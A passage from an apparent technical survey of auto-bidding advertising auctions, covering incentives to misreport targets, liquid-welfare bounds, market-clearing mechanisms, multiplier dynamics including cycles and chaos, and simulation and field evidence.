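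If first-price bidders can vary their multipliers, they can again gain from false reports. Alimohammadi and colleagues show this in a model with a very large number of tiny ad views. Each bidder matches the highest rival bid on every view it wants, so it pays what it would in a second-price auction. The two auctions therefore have the same winners, payments and incentive problem.

They extend the negative result to every truthful auction that always sells the item, treats bidders alike and depends only on the ratios between bids. Mehta's randomised auction, RAND, meets all three conditions, so its better efficiency guarantee doesn't solve the reporting problem.

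For two advertisers, Alimohammadi and colleagues also give sufficient conditions for true reports to be best in both first-price and second-price auctions. The conditions are that, when ad views are ordered by the ratio of advertiser 1's value to advertiser 2's, this ratio rises at a steady or slowing rate and advertiser 2's value never falls. They interpret this to mean that advertisers have little reason to misreport when competition is intense for every ad view, but they don't test that interpretation on market data.

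### What false reports do to the efficiency limits

The limit of 2 still holds if advertisers misreport, but it then applies to liquid welfare calculated from the reported targets. In the second-price example, the two measures can move in opposite directions:

| Outcome | Liquid welfare at true targets | Liquid welfare at reported targets |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser 1 reports $6 and wins item 1 | $1,031 | $1,031 |
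| Advertiser 1 reports $4 and wins items 1 and 2 | $1,120 | $980 |

The false report leads to the best possible allocation, while a platform that measures efficiency from the reports would see a decline.

False reports can also weaken the guarantee. If advertisers have no budget limits and report at least a fraction h of their true targets, the maximum liquid welfare at reported targets is at least h times the maximum at true targets. The auction achieves at least half the maximum at reported targets, so the limit measured at true targets is 2/h. If advertisers may report as little as half their true targets, the limit rises from 2 to 4. It stays at 2 if they all understate by the same percentage, because this reduces every value in proportion.

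Feng, Lucier and Slivkins proved a price of anarchy of at most 4 for advertisers who choose their budgets strategically, a result that Caragiannis and colleagues cite in their 2026 work on platform revenue. This bound holds even if the advertisers randomise their choices.

### Designing an auction around what is private

Instead of running a standard auction, a platform could design one around the information it lacks. In *The Landscape of Auto-bidding Auctions* (2021), Balseiro, Deng and colleagues study which missing information prevents a platform from reaching the allocation it would choose if it knew everything. Aggarwal and colleagues summarise their results for bidders with targets and no budget limits:

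| Private information | Value maximisers | Profit maximisers |
|---|---|---|
| Values only | Attainable | Not attainable |
| Targets only | Attainable | Not attainable |
| Values and targets | Not attainable in general | Not attainable |

When only targets are private, a first-price auction with uniform bidding is enough for value maximisers. In the three-item example, the platform would collect $420 from advertiser 1 and $700 from advertiser 2, a total equal to the best possible liquid welfare. A profit maximiser in advertiser 1's position would report $3.04 instead of its true target. The platform has to leave it some profit to get it to report truthfully, and designs that limit this profit can distort the allocation.

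Many of these papers assume that the platform knows the values, which is most plausible when it also runs the auto-bidder.

Golrezaei, Lobel and Paes Leme (*Auction Design for ROI-Constrained Buyers*, 2021) look for the auction that earns the most from profit maximisers who also require a minimum average return. The bidders' values are private and the required return is public. Aggarwal and colleagues report that when all bidders require the same return, the best auction is a second-price auction with either the usual revenue-maximising reserve, a lower reserve, or no reserve and a payment to bidders for taking part.

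For example, with two bidders whose values are evenly distributed between $0 and $1, the usual reserve price is 50 cents. Winners get an average of $1.40 of value per dollar spent with that reserve, and $2 without one.

| Required value per dollar | Best auction |
|---|---|
| Up to $1.40 | Reserve of 50 cents |
| Between $1.40 and $2 | Lower reserve |
| Above $2 | No reserve, plus a payment to bidders |

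A stricter requirement makes this auction more efficient. The 50-cent reserve leaves the item unsold a quarter of the time and loses an eighth of the possible value, whereas an auction without a reserve always sells it to the bidder who values it more.

The platform may also gain nothing by asking buyers for their targets. *Optimal Mechanisms for a Value Maximizer* (Balseiro and colleagues, 2024) considers a single value maximiser whose value and target are both private. If the platform can't randomise, its best option is to set one price for buying the item and one subsidy for not buying it, whatever the buyer's target. The subsidy offsets part of what the buyer pays at other times, so the buyer can afford a higher price and still meet its average target. Aggarwal and colleagues describe this result only for one buyer and for allocations without randomness.

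### Market-clearing prices for private budgets and targets

Campaigns often have a budget as well as a target, and the advertiser may misstate both. In *Mechanism Design via Market Clearing-Prices for Value Maximizers*, Liu, Shen and Wang (2026) assume that the platform knows each advertiser's values but not its budget or target. Advertisers report these limits, and the platform sets prices at which total demand equals supply.

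To do so, it chooses a multiplier wᵢ for each advertiser and a price pⱼ for each item to minimise

Σⱼ pⱼ − Σᵢ Bᵢ ln wᵢ

subject to pⱼ ≥ wᵢvᵢⱼ and wᵢ ≤ 1/τᵢ. The first condition makes each price equal to the highest bid, where a bid is the advertiser's multiplier times its value. The second stops an advertiser from paying more per dollar of value than its target allows. The logarithm raises each multiplier until the advertiser has either spent its budget or reached the limit set by its target.

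For example, the earlier advertiser with a $10 budget could face a different rival for each item, each with a budget and target that let it bid its full value.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser's value | $12 | $9 | $10 |
| Advertiser's bid (multiplier 2/3) | $8 | $6 | $6.67 |
| Rival's bid | $4 | $6 | $8 |
| Price | $8 | $6 | $8 |
| Advertiser's share | All | One third | None |

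The advertiser spends $8 on item 1 and $2 on a third of item 2. The tied item must be split because no price alone would balance demand and supply. A rival limited by its target wants all of item 2 at $6 and none of it at $6.01.

The outcome is the same as in a first-price auction with uniform bidding. Liu and colleagues prove that no value maximiser gains by misreporting its budget or target. For example, if the advertiser reported a budget of $8, it would lose its share of item 2.

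The mechanism collects at least half the revenue a platform could collect if it knew all budgets and targets. In the example, it collects $22, while the maximum is $24.67. To reach the maximum, the platform would have to give the advertiser only five sixths of item 1 and still charge the advertiser $10.

The mechanism's revenue can fall to just over half of the maximum when an advertiser with a small budget has a very high value. Suppose one advertiser values an item at $100 but has only $1, and a rival with plenty of money values it at 99 cents. The first advertiser buys the whole item for $1. A platform with full information could sell that advertiser 1% of the item for $1 and sell the rest to the rival for 98 cents, collecting $1.98. The mechanism collects the maximum if every advertiser is limited only by its budget, or if every advertiser is limited only by its target.

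Liu and colleagues assume that no single buyer can afford all the items, which seems safe on a large platform. Their assumption that advertisers are pure value maximisers matters more, because the mechanism charges advertisers as much as their reported limits allow.

An online version works without knowing all the auctions in advance. Each auto-bidder sets its multiplier to its budget per auction divided by the average value it has won per auction so far, up to the limit set by its target. If it has 1 cent to spend per auction and has won an average of 2 cents of value, its multiplier is one half. Over m auctions, each advertiser's total value falls short of the equilibrium level by an amount that grows roughly as √m. This holds if all auto-bidders follow the same rule and values come independently from continuous distributions.

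Caragiannis and colleagues show that the gap between half and full revenue comes from charging everyone the same price for an item. In one of their examples, a buyer with a $6 budget values a good at $10, and a buyer with a $4 budget values it at $4. With separate prices, the platform can sell 60% to the first buyer for $6 and 40% to the second for $1.60, for a total of $7.60. With one price, it can collect at most $6. Their first-price pacing equilibrium gives the same outcome as the market-clearing one once values are scaled by the targets, but they assume that buyers report truthfully.

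No method that charges every advertiser the same price for a good can guarantee more than half of the revenue possible when prices can differ between advertisers. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within about 0.1% of the maximum revenue possible with single prices. Caragiannis and colleagues still favour single prices, because charging two advertisers different prices for the same good raises fairness concerns and possibly legal ones.

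They also study campaigns that start and end on different days. If the platform recalculates the equilibrium each day from the active campaigns and their remaining budgets, it collects at least a quarter of what it could have collected by charging separate prices with full knowledge of future campaigns. No method without this knowledge can guarantee more than about 85% of that amount.

### Profit maximisers who require a minimum return

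Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Auction Design with ROI-Constrained Bidders*, allow both the value v and the required return r to be private. Their bidders maximise profit but won't pay more than v/r for the item. A bidder who values it at $10 and requires $2 of value per dollar spent will pay at most $5. The requirement applies to a single auction rather than to an average across auctions.

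Let x(v, c) be the chance of winning for a bidder who reports value v and cap c. Zhuang and colleagues prove that in any truthful auction its expected payment must be

v·x(v, c) − ∫₀ᶜ x(z, z) dz − ∫꜀ᵛ x(z, c) dz.

The platform's rule for choosing winners therefore determines the prices. For example, if a bidder wins whenever its cap is above $5, the formula gives a price of $5.

Without randomness, only the caps matter, and the revenue-maximising design is close to the standard one for profit maximisers, with caps in place of values. If all caps come from the same suitably regular distribution, the highest cap wins if it exceeds a reserve. A bidder who values the item at $6 and only needs to break even has a cap of $6, and would beat the bidder with a value of $10 and a cap of $5. This outcome agrees with liquid welfare, which counts the second bidder's value as $5.

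A tie can give a bidder a reason to overstate its cap. If the bidder with a cap of $5 loses a tie at $5, it could report a cap of $5.50, win for $5 and make a profit of $5. Zhuang and colleagues prevent this by adding a small increment, such as a cent, to both the cap needed to win and the price. The item can then go unsold when the top two caps are less than a cent apart.

As the increment shrinks, the revenue approaches the highest possible for a truthful auction without randomness. It is also at least about 1/R of the highest revenue of any truthful auction, including those with randomness, where R is the largest return that any bidder might require. The guaranteed share is about half if nobody requires more than $2 per dollar, but about a fifth if some bidders might require $5. The platform must know the distributions of values and required returns.

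Randomness can raise revenue but reduce efficiency. Suppose a single bidder is known to value the item at $10, and its cap is equally likely to be anywhere from $5 to $10. The revenue-maximizing fixed price is $5, at which the item always sells. Zhuang and colleagues' formula instead prices the chance of winning, with the first 30 percentage points free and each further point costing 10 cents.

| Bidder's cap | Chance it buys | Expected payment |
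|---|---|---|
| $5 | 61% | $3.03 |
| $6 | 76% | $4.55 |
| $6.97 or more | 100% | $6.97 |

A bidder with a cap of $5 buys only a 61% chance of winning because a larger chance would cost more than $5 per expected win. Average revenue rises from $5 to $6.07, but the item goes unsold about 9% of the time. The best price list is still unknown when both the value and the required return are private, even for one bidder.

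### Why a profit-seeking firm would set a target

Many firms use software that maximises value, which is odd if they want profit. One explanation that Aggarwal and colleagues describe is that management decides how much to spend on advertising, while a separate department or an agency runs the campaigns. Their interests differ slightly, so management gives the department or agency a simple goal, such as more sales, and a clear limit on cost.

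Another explanation is distrust of the platform. In *Auctions Without Commitment in the Auto-bidding World*, Perlroth and Mehta (2023) study a platform that can change the rules after seeing the bids, for instance by raising reserve prices. Suppose a sale is worth $10 to a firm. If its software bids up to $10 for each expected sale, the platform can set the reserve just below $10 and take nearly all the profit. If the firm instead sets a target of $6, the platform can't collect more than $6 per sale on average without breaking the target.

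Perlroth and Mehta show that a profit-maximising advertiser facing such a platform prefers software with a target to software that maximises profit. The platform also earns more revenue by offering the target, because advertisers would shade their bids heavily if it allowed only profit-maximising software.

In this account, advertisers use the target as a bargaining tool, so it need not equal what a sale is worth to them, and liquid welfare becomes a weaker measure of efficiency. Suppose the firm with the $6 target competes with an advertiser that values a sale at $8 and sets a target of $8. If both are equally likely to make a sale, liquid welfare is higher when the second advertiser wins, although the first values the sale more. Liquid welfare still measures how much the platform could collect given the reported targets, but it no longer identifies the advertiser who values the ad most.

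An advertiser that isn't trying to deceive anyone may still have to report different targets to different platforms. Suppose it wants an average cost of $10 per sale, and one platform can deliver 100 sales at $5 each while another can deliver 50 at $15 each. If the advertiser enters $10 on both, it gets only the first 100 sales, but if it enters $15 on the second, it gets all 150 at an average of $8.33. The second platform would then count each sale at $15 in its liquid welfare, although the advertiser's overall target is $10.

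## Whether auto-bidders settle into an equilibrium (2022 to 2026)

Most bounds on efficiency loss assume that every bidder has already found its best bids. Real auto-bidders are still searching for theirs, and each adjustment changes the prices that others face. Research since 2022 shows that this process may never settle, but that liquid welfare can still stay above half of the best possible level.

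### How an auto-bidder adjusts its multiplier

An auto-bidder doesn't need to know its rivals' bids to look for the right multiplier. It can raise the multiplier when its target has slack and lower it when it has overspent. With values scaled so that τ = 1, the simplest rule is

new multiplier = old multiplier + η × (value won − payment),

where η is the step size. Take the earlier example of four items worth $10, $6, $2 and $1 to the bidder, at prices of $4, $9, $5 and $3. If the same items are for sale in every round and η is 0.2, a bidder that starts at its scaled values adjusts as follows:

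| Round | Multiplier | Items won | Value | Payment | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | First | $10 | $4 | $6 |
| 2 | 2.2 | First two | $16 | $13 | $3 |
| 3 | 2.8 | First three | $18 | $18 | $0 |

The bidder's multiplier then stays at 2.8. If it had started at 3.5, the bidder would have won all four items and paid $21 for $19 of value. The multiplier would then have dropped to 3.1 and then to 2.7, where it would have stopped.

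In *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024) study a version of this rule in which the multiplier changes continuously, at a rate equal to the slack. They note that heating systems use the same kind of control.

The rule keeps the bidder close to its target on average even if the multiplier never settles. Each dollar of overspending lowers the multiplier by η, so the multiplier reflects the bidder's total slack so far. If the multiplier stays between 0 and 10 and η is 0.2, total overspending cannot exceed $50, or half a cent per round over 10,000 rounds.

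### Why an equilibrium may need a tie

When several bidders adjust their bids at once, an equilibrium may not exist unless tied bidders can share an item. Suppose bidder 1 values item 1 at $0.50 and item 2 at $1, while bidder 2 values only item 2, at $3. Neither bids below value, and a bidder with slack keeps raising its multiplier.

If bidder 2 always won item 2, bidder 1 would have 50 cents of slack and would raise its bids until bidder 2 had to pay more than $3. If bidder 1 always won item 2, it would pay at least $3 for two items that are worth $1.50 to it. The only equilibrium is a tie at $3 in which bidder 1 wins item 2 a quarter of the time and pays, on average, 75 cents for 75 cents of value. Breaking the tie with a fair coin would not work, because bidder 1 would then pay an average of $1.50 for $1 of value.

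According to Anagnostides and colleagues, Li and Tang found that an ordinary equilibrium can fail to exist whatever rule the auction uses to break ties. Li and Tang therefore made the division of tied items part of the equilibrium. Conitzer and colleagues had earlier defined a similar equilibrium for bidders with budgets. Li and Tang's version also caps the multipliers, because a bidder with slack in its constraints and nothing left to buy would otherwise raise its bids forever. With both changes, an equilibrium always exists.

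Chen and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard for bidders with budgets, and Li and Tang proved the same for bidders with targets. A fast general method is therefore unlikely to exist, as with GSP shopping ads.

If PPAD-hard problems have no fast algorithm, the result also means that no simple update rule always leads auto-bidders to an equilibrium within a reasonable number of rounds. If one did, a computer could find equilibria quickly by simulating the bidders. But PPAD-hardness is about the most difficult markets, and bidders in an ordinary market may still settle quickly.

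### Finding a better equilibrium than the worst

A market can have several equilibria, and a platform might want to compute a good one and steer the auto-bidders towards it. Every equilibrium has at least half of the best possible liquid welfare, so any equilibrium is within a factor of 2 of the best one. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an equilibrium whose welfare is within a factor of 1.99 of the best equilibrium's, or within any other constant factor below 2. Li and Tang had previously ruled out only some factor that could be very close to 1.

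Deciding whether a market has an equilibrium with at least 51% of the best possible liquid welfare is NP-hard. In the markets used for the proof, finding an equilibrium is easy, so the difficulty comes entirely from choosing among equilibria.

The proof starts from the label cover problem, in which every point in a network needs a label and each link between two points allows only certain pairs of labels. It is NP-hard to distinguish networks where some labeling satisfies every link from networks where no labeling satisfies more than, say, 1% of them.

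Anagnostides and colleagues translate such a network into a market of second-price auctions. Each point gets one bidder per possible label, and a bidder with a high multiplier means that the point has that bidder's label. All the bidders for a point place the same very high value on one extra item. If two of them used high multipliers, the winner would pay far more for this item than it is worth and miss its target, so a point can have at most one label. Further bidders work like logic gates that check whether the labels at the two ends of a link are compatible.

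Finally, each link has its own bidder, who always wins an item worth about $1 to it. The price of that item depends on the labels:

| | Link satisfied | Link not satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the link bidder's item | About $1 | Almost nothing |
| Link bidder's slack | Almost none | About $1 |
| Winner of a second item, worth $1 to a rival | The rival | The link bidder |
| Liquid welfare per link | About $2 | About $1 |

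The right-hand column is the two-item example. If all links can be satisfied, some equilibrium is worth about $2 per link, but if at most 1% can, every equilibrium is worth at most about $1.01 per link. A method that guaranteed an approximation factor of 1.9 could distinguish these cases and so solve label cover.

Revenue is even harder to approximate, since no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a constant factor unless P = NP. Reserve prices based on estimated values make the welfare problem somewhat easier. With reserves of accuracy g, the proof rules out factors below 2/(1 + g), while any equilibrium is within a factor of 2 − g, so a fast method might do better than picking an arbitrary equilibrium.

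Anagnostides and colleagues also drop the equilibrium requirement and consider sequences of bids in which bidders meet their targets only on average and raise their multipliers after a long period of surplus. It is still NP-hard for the platform to find a sequence whose welfare is within a factor of 1.22 of the best one.

### Two bidders settle, but three may not

The equilibrium the bidders reach can depend on where they start. In an example from Paes Leme and colleagues, bidder 1 values two items at $2 and $1, and bidder 2 values them at $1 and $2. As long as each bidder wins the item it values at $2, its slack is $2 minus $1 times its rival's multiplier.

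If both bidders start with the same multiplier, both end at 2 and each keeps its preferred item, for a liquid welfare of $4. But suppose bidder 1 starts at 2 and bidder 2 at 2.1. Bidder 1 pays $2.10 for an item worth $2 and has to lower its multiplier, which makes bidder 2's item cheaper. With a step size of 0.5, the multipliers move to 1.95 and 2.10, then to 1.90 and 2.13, and the gap keeps growing. The multipliers approach 1 and 2, where bidder 2 takes both items and pays $3 for $3 of value. Liquid welfare is then $3, a quarter less than the possible $4.

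Paes Leme and colleagues prove that two bidders always reach some equilibrium if their multipliers stay bounded and each item is a tiny part of the market. Raising a multiplier that is already above 1 always reduces the bidder's own slack. As a result, any region of starting multipliers keeps shrinking in area as the multipliers change over time. A repeating cycle would enclose a region whose area stayed the same, so no such cycle can exist.

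The argument works only in two dimensions. With three bidders, Paes Leme and colleagues found a cycle by simulation. The bidders' average values roughly follow this pattern:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | $2 | $1 | $0 |
| Bidder 2 | $0 | $2 | $1 |
| Bidder 3 | $1 | $0 | $2 |

Bidder 1 sets the price of bidder 2's best item, bidder 2 sets the price of bidder 3's, and bidder 3 sets the price of bidder 1's. If bidder 1 raises its multiplier, bidder 2 pays more and has to lower its own. Bidder 3 then pays less and raises its multiplier, so bidder 1 pays more and has to undo its original increase. The same chain then runs in the opposite direction. In the simulations, three random starting points all led to the same endless cycle.

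With four bidders in such a ring, raising one bidder's multiplier leads the others to adjust in ways that raise it further, and the market settles with alternate bidders at high multipliers. With five bidders, the multipliers cycle again. When Paes Leme and colleagues linked three rings of three bidders, the multipliers combined two cycles that never lined up, so the pattern never exactly repeated.

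Changing the pricing rule can stop the cycling. In one market with two linked rings, Paes Leme and colleagues charged winners a weighted average of the first and second price, and the cycling stopped once the first price had a weight of about 15%. They also prove that, with uniform bidding in a pure first-price auction, all multipliers converge to 1 in any market where no single item matters much.

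### Chaos

The patterns in these rings are regular enough to predict. But *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same update rule can produce chaos, in which tiny differences at the start grow until prediction becomes impossible. The bidders in the paper have targets but no budgets and compete in second-price auctions, some with reserve prices.

Their main theorem applies to any system of variables that stay within fixed bounds, where each variable's rate of change is a weighted sum of all the variables plus a function of that variable alone. For each such system, there is an auction market containing bidders whose multipliers follow the same equations as closely as one likes. One such system is Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for its chaotic behaviour.

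The main obstacle is that a rise in one bidder's multiplier usually raises its rivals' prices and reduces their slack, but the circuit also needs variables that increase each other. Anagnostides and colleagues solve this by adding a mirror bidder for each multiplier m. The mirror bidder wins an item whose price rises with m, so its own multiplier falls as m rises and stays close to 3 − m. Anything that falls when the mirror bidder's multiplier rises therefore increases with m. Items with chosen reserve prices implement the circuit's single-variable functions.

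When Anagnostides and colleagues simulated the resulting market, the gap between two paths that started close together doubled about every five units of time. The evidence for chaos is partly numerical, because the theorem matches the market's rates of change to those of Chua's circuit but does not guarantee that the market's path stays close to the circuit's. The researchers checked by computer that the market keeps the geometric property used in an earlier proof that the circuit is chaotic, but without the error bounds a full proof would need.

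They do have a full proof of chaos for bidders who adjust in separate steps, and it needs only two bidders and two items. With the values of $2 and $1 from the two-bidder example, suppose both bidders start at the same multiplier m and multiply it in each round by e raised to the power η × slack. The next multiplier is then

m × e^(η(2 − m)).

At a step size of 0.9, the multiplier settles at 2. At about 1.1, it alternates between 1 and 3, and from about 1.61, it is provably chaotic. These are large steps. If the software never bids below value, the chaos in this example disappears and the multiplier alternates between two levels.

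Chaos does not always reduce welfare. In this example, both bidders always use the same multiplier, so each keeps its $2 item and liquid welfare stays at $4. But Anagnostides and colleagues also give an example in which a single bidder faces many small items with different reserve prices. At a step size of 3, average welfare and revenue are both about 1.33 for almost every starting point, compared with 2 at equilibrium. The bidder meets its target on average, but it switches between buying expensive items at a loss and missing items it could have bought at a profit.

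### Why welfare can hold up without an equilibrium

For bidders with targets and no budgets, the limit of 2 in second-price auctions holds even without an equilibrium, as long as nobody bids below value and total payments, which can be summed over many rounds, don't exceed total value. In the model of Paes Leme and colleagues, a multiplier that starts at 1 or above stays there, and the update rule keeps average overspending close to zero. So even if bids keep cycling, the loss over a long enough period is at most about half of the best possible liquid welfare.

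Budgets complicate this argument, because a bidder may spend many rounds bidding below value and still have money left at the end. Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions*, solve the problem for bidders who have budgets but no average targets and never bid above value. Each bidder divides its budget by the number of rounds to get a spending rate ρ. It bids value/(1 + μ) and updates μ after every round:

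new μ = old μ + ε × (payment − ρ),

where ε is the step size and μ can't fall below zero. (The 2024 survey by Aggarwal and colleagues prints this rule with the opposite sign, which would make a bidder that underspends bid even less.)

Suppose ρ is $1, ε is 0.1 and μ starts at zero. The bidder pays $3 in the first round, so μ rises to 0.2. The bidder then wins nothing for two rounds, and μ falls to 0.1 and back to zero. Its spending over the three rounds averages exactly $1 per round, which equals ρ. Apart from small rounding errors, average spending equals ρ over any period in which μ starts and ends at zero and stays above zero in between, because the increases and decreases in μ must cancel.

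Every round therefore falls into one of two groups for a bidder that doesn't run out of money:

- **μ is above zero.** The bidder spends about ρ per round on average. The best allocation can't count more than ρ per round for this bidder on average, since its budget caps its contribution.
- **μ is zero.** The bidder bids its full value. If it loses an item it should have won, someone else pays at least that value.

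A bidder that spends its whole budget already contributes as much as it can. Adding everything up gives the same limit of 2. Gaitonde and colleagues prove this for first-price, second-price and GSP auctions.

The guarantee is for expected welfare and includes an error per auction that shrinks as the number of auctions grows. With ten bidders and a million auctions, this error is about 4% of the highest possible item value, ignoring constants. That could be significant if most items are worth far less than that maximum.

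The proof also assumes that values are drawn from the same distribution in every round, independently of earlier rounds. Otherwise, a bidder might shade its bids in the rounds when the best allocation would give it the most value. Within a round, values may be correlated across bidders in any way.

*Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* extends the result to bidders with both a budget and a target. The software keeps one multiplier for each limit, bids the lower of the two amounts, and updates both multipliers after every round. The target multiplier starts at the bidder's scaled value and rises above it only after the bidder has built up slack. With small enough steps, this ensures that the bidder never breaks its target or budget, even temporarily. It also ensures that the bidder bids below scaled value only because of the budget, so the earlier split of rounds into two groups still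 works. The guarantee is again half of the best possible liquid welfare.

Both results require every bidder to use this kind of algorithm, which is plausible if the platform supplies all the auto-bidders. Gaitonde and colleagues show that their guarantee also holds for several related update rules. But good results for each bidder don't guarantee high liquid welfare. They prove that in second-price auctions with budgets, liquid welfare can be arbitrarily low even if no bidder could have earned noticeably more with another fixed multiplier.

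This can happen if the profit maximisers in the earlier example repeat their bids in every round, so that a $20 bid keeps winning an item worth only $1 to its bidder. Neither bidder regrets its bid, because the winner pays nothing and the loser would have to pay $20 for an item worth $10 to it. In a first-price auction, the winner would pay $20 each time and soon regret it.

First-price auctions allow a welfare guarantee based on regret alone. *Liquid Welfare Guarantees for No-Regret Learning in Sequential Budgeted Auctions* (Fikioris and Tardos, 2022) studies profit maximisers with budgets and no targets. If each bidder earns at least as much as it would have with the best fixed shading multiplier, the best possible liquid welfare is at most about 2.41 times the achieved level. This holds even if the bidders use different algorithms and an adversary chooses their values. The worst-case ratio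 is at least 2, so the bound cannot be improved below that.

The condition on profit is the weak point. When an adversary chooses the values, no algorithm can always match the profit of the best fixed multiplier, because whether to spend the budget now or save it depends on future values. Fikioris and Tardos's algorithm guarantees only a fraction of that profit, equal to the budget per round divided by the highest possible value. For a bidder with a budget of 25 cents per round and values of up to $1, the fraction is a quarter. If every bidder earns only that fraction, the welfare bound weakens from 2.41 to roughly 4.5.

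## Losses measured in simulations and real markets (2021 to 2026)

Simulations with many advertisers suggest that the loss is usually several percent, far below the 50% that a price of anarchy of 2 allows. Evidence from real markets is more limited. It indicates that some buyers have return targets, but no published field experiment seems to have measured how much value a platform loses because of them.

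### Boosts tested on search-engine data

In 2021, Deng and colleagues tested boosts, which the platform adds to bids when ranking them and deducts from the winner's price. Their auction data came from a major search engine, but the budgets and targets were synthetic.

Researchers measure a loss against the best possible allocation, which is hard to find in a large market. Deng and colleagues avoided the search by choosing the allocation first and fitting the budgets to it. They gave each budget-limited bidder a random factor μ between 0 and 1, and every other bidder a factor of 1. They then ranked bidders in each auction by μ times value and set each limited bidder's budget to the total value it won.

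No other allocation can have higher liquid welfare. A bidder with budget B that wins value V contributes the smaller of the two, which is at most

(1 − μ)B + μV.

The first term is fixed, and ranking by μ times value maximizes the sum of the second terms. In the chosen allocation, V equals B for every limited bidder, so each contribution reaches its upper limit.

The simulated bidders adjusted their multipliers for 25 rounds without boosts and another 25 with them. The table shows the final change in VCG auctions compared with no boosts. GSP results were within about a quarter of a percentage point of these.

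| Boost weight c | Welfare, uniform boosts | Revenue, uniform boosts | Welfare, benchmark boosts | Revenue, benchmark boosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +1.8% | +1.4% | +6.0% | +5.6% |
| 0.6 | +2.3% | +1.7% | +7.3% | +6.7% |
| 0.9 | +2.2% | +1.5% | +7.8% | +7.0% |
| 1.2 | +2.0% | +1.2% | +8.1% | +7.1% |
| 1.5 | +1.8% | +0.9% | +8.2% | +7.1% |

Benchmark boosts did better because they take budgets into account, and welfare kept rising as they grew.

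Revenue fell in the first round, then eventually rose above its starting level as the bidders raised their multipliers. With benchmark boosts, revenue stopped growing at the highest weights because some bidders could not use their remaining slack, though welfare still rose a little.

If boosts raised welfare by 8.2%, welfare without them was at most 92.4% of the best possible, a loss of at least 7.6%. The theoretical guarantee for a weight of 1.5 is 71% of the best possible welfare, so the loss without boosts was at most 34% if the simulated bidders kept to their targets and budgets.

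A real platform would probably gain less from benchmark boosts, because it would have to estimate both the values and the best allocation. Deng and colleagues say they wanted to check their theory, not estimate the potential gains in a working ad system.

### First-price, GSP and VCG compared

Deng and colleagues' 2023 simulation of finer bid adjustment in GSP also compared auction formats. They generated 100 markets in which every advertiser and query had random features, and an advertiser valued a query more if their features matched well. Up to 15 of the best-matching advertisers competed for the slots on each page. Welfare was total scaled value minus the cost of the ads to users, and profit was total payment minus that cost.

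When each bidder used one multiplier, welfare was 4.6% higher in first-price auctions than in GSP auctions, and 2.6% lower in VCG auctions. First-price auctions with one multiplier per bidder produce the best possible allocation in this setting, so these differences can be converted into losses relative to that allocation. The last column shows the losses when bidders could choose a separate multiplier for each of many small groups of queries.

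| Auction | Average multiplier | Welfare loss, one multiplier | Welfare loss, many multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 1.00 | 0% | 1.0% |
| GSP | 2.63 | 4.4% | 4.7% |
| VCG | 3.66 | 6.9% | 6.9% |

GSP did better than VCG on average, which worst-case theory would not predict. With separate multipliers, the possible loss has no upper limit in GSP but is at most half in VCG. VCG charges less than GSP for the same bids, so its bidders have more slack and raise their multipliers further. Deng and colleagues suggest that higher multipliers also differ more between bidders, so more slots go to the wrong advertiser. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because they used the average multiplier as a rough indicator of these differences.

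Some of the loss may instead come from showing ads that harm users more than they benefit advertisers. Overbidding can cause this even if every bidder uses the same multiplier. The reported totals combine both kinds of loss.

Finer adjustment had the largest effect in first-price auctions, where it lowered welfare by 1.0% and profit by 1.3%. It had no effect in VCG. In GSP, welfare fell slightly and profit rose by 0.5%. With the finest adjustment, welfare was still 3.9% higher and profit 2.8% higher in first-price auctions than in GSP.

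The advantage of first-price auctions with one multiplier has a reported range of 3.7% to 5.5%. That range covers only random variation between the generated markets, and not any differences they may all share from real ones.

### Boosts when bids stay fixed

*AuctionNet* (2024) is a simulated ad market based on a real advertising platform, with a dataset covering 10 million ad opportunities and 48 auto-bidders. In *Certified Boost Design for Quality-Aware Auto-Bidding* (2025), Yan, Huo and colleagues used this simulated market to measure total welfare, which they defined as liquid welfare plus the publisher's assessment of each ad's quality.

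The table shows the average share of the best possible welfare over five simulated periods. In the last column, the researchers doubled the strongest rival's bid after the platform had set its boosts.

| Ranking | Original bids | Strongest rival's bid doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Bid plus quality, no boosts | 90% | 86% |
| Boosts just large enough for the right ad to win | 99% | 91% |
| Boosts with a wider margin | 99% | 98% |

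Ranking by bids alone achieved only 81%, because it left out quality. The wider margin helped when a rival's bid changed, but it also reduced the winner's payment.

KPI targets did not cause these losses, because the simulated bidders had none. Their budgets also never ran out, and they did not react to the boosts. Real bidders would have a strong reason to react, because if the chosen winner bids below its value, the wider-margin boost also makes up the difference. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, an advertiser that values an ad view at $7 pays $2.75 if it bids $7, but if it bids $0, it still wins and pays nothing.

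### Evidence that buyers have return targets

The best market evidence comes from a field experiment that randomised reserve prices on Google's ad exchange, AdX. Golrezaei, Lobel and Paes Leme analysed the data in *Auction Design for ROI-Constrained Buyers*, which first circulated in 2018, and found that a significant set of buyers lowered their bids when reserves rose.

A reserve on one item can lead a buyer with an average target to lower its bids on other items, which an unconstrained profit maximiser would not do in a second-price auction. For example, the earlier bidder values four items at $10, $6, $2 and $1, faces prices of $4, $9, $5 and $3, and can use a multiplier of up to 3. If a reserve raises the price of the first item to $7, the bidder has $3 less slack and can no longer buy the third item without missing its target. Its multiplier can then be at most 2.5, so its bids fall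 even on items whose reserves have not changed.

Golrezaei and colleagues show that minimum-return constraints can explain what the buyers did, but they model buyers who have such a constraint and still want profit. The experiment therefore supports the constraint in the theory more than the assumption that bidders maximise value. It doesn't show how often buyers overbid and take ad views from advertisers who value them more.

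Golrezaei and colleagues estimate from the same data that auctions designed for these buyers could greatly increase revenue and the buyers' welfare. The experiment changed only reserve prices, so it did not test these auctions.

Other buyers may need a minimum number of ad views to reach enough people, and might raise their bids after losing views to a reserve price. *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* found signs that advertisers had such a minimum. It also describes a field experiment at a major publisher, where setting reserve prices raised revenue by 35% compared with having none.

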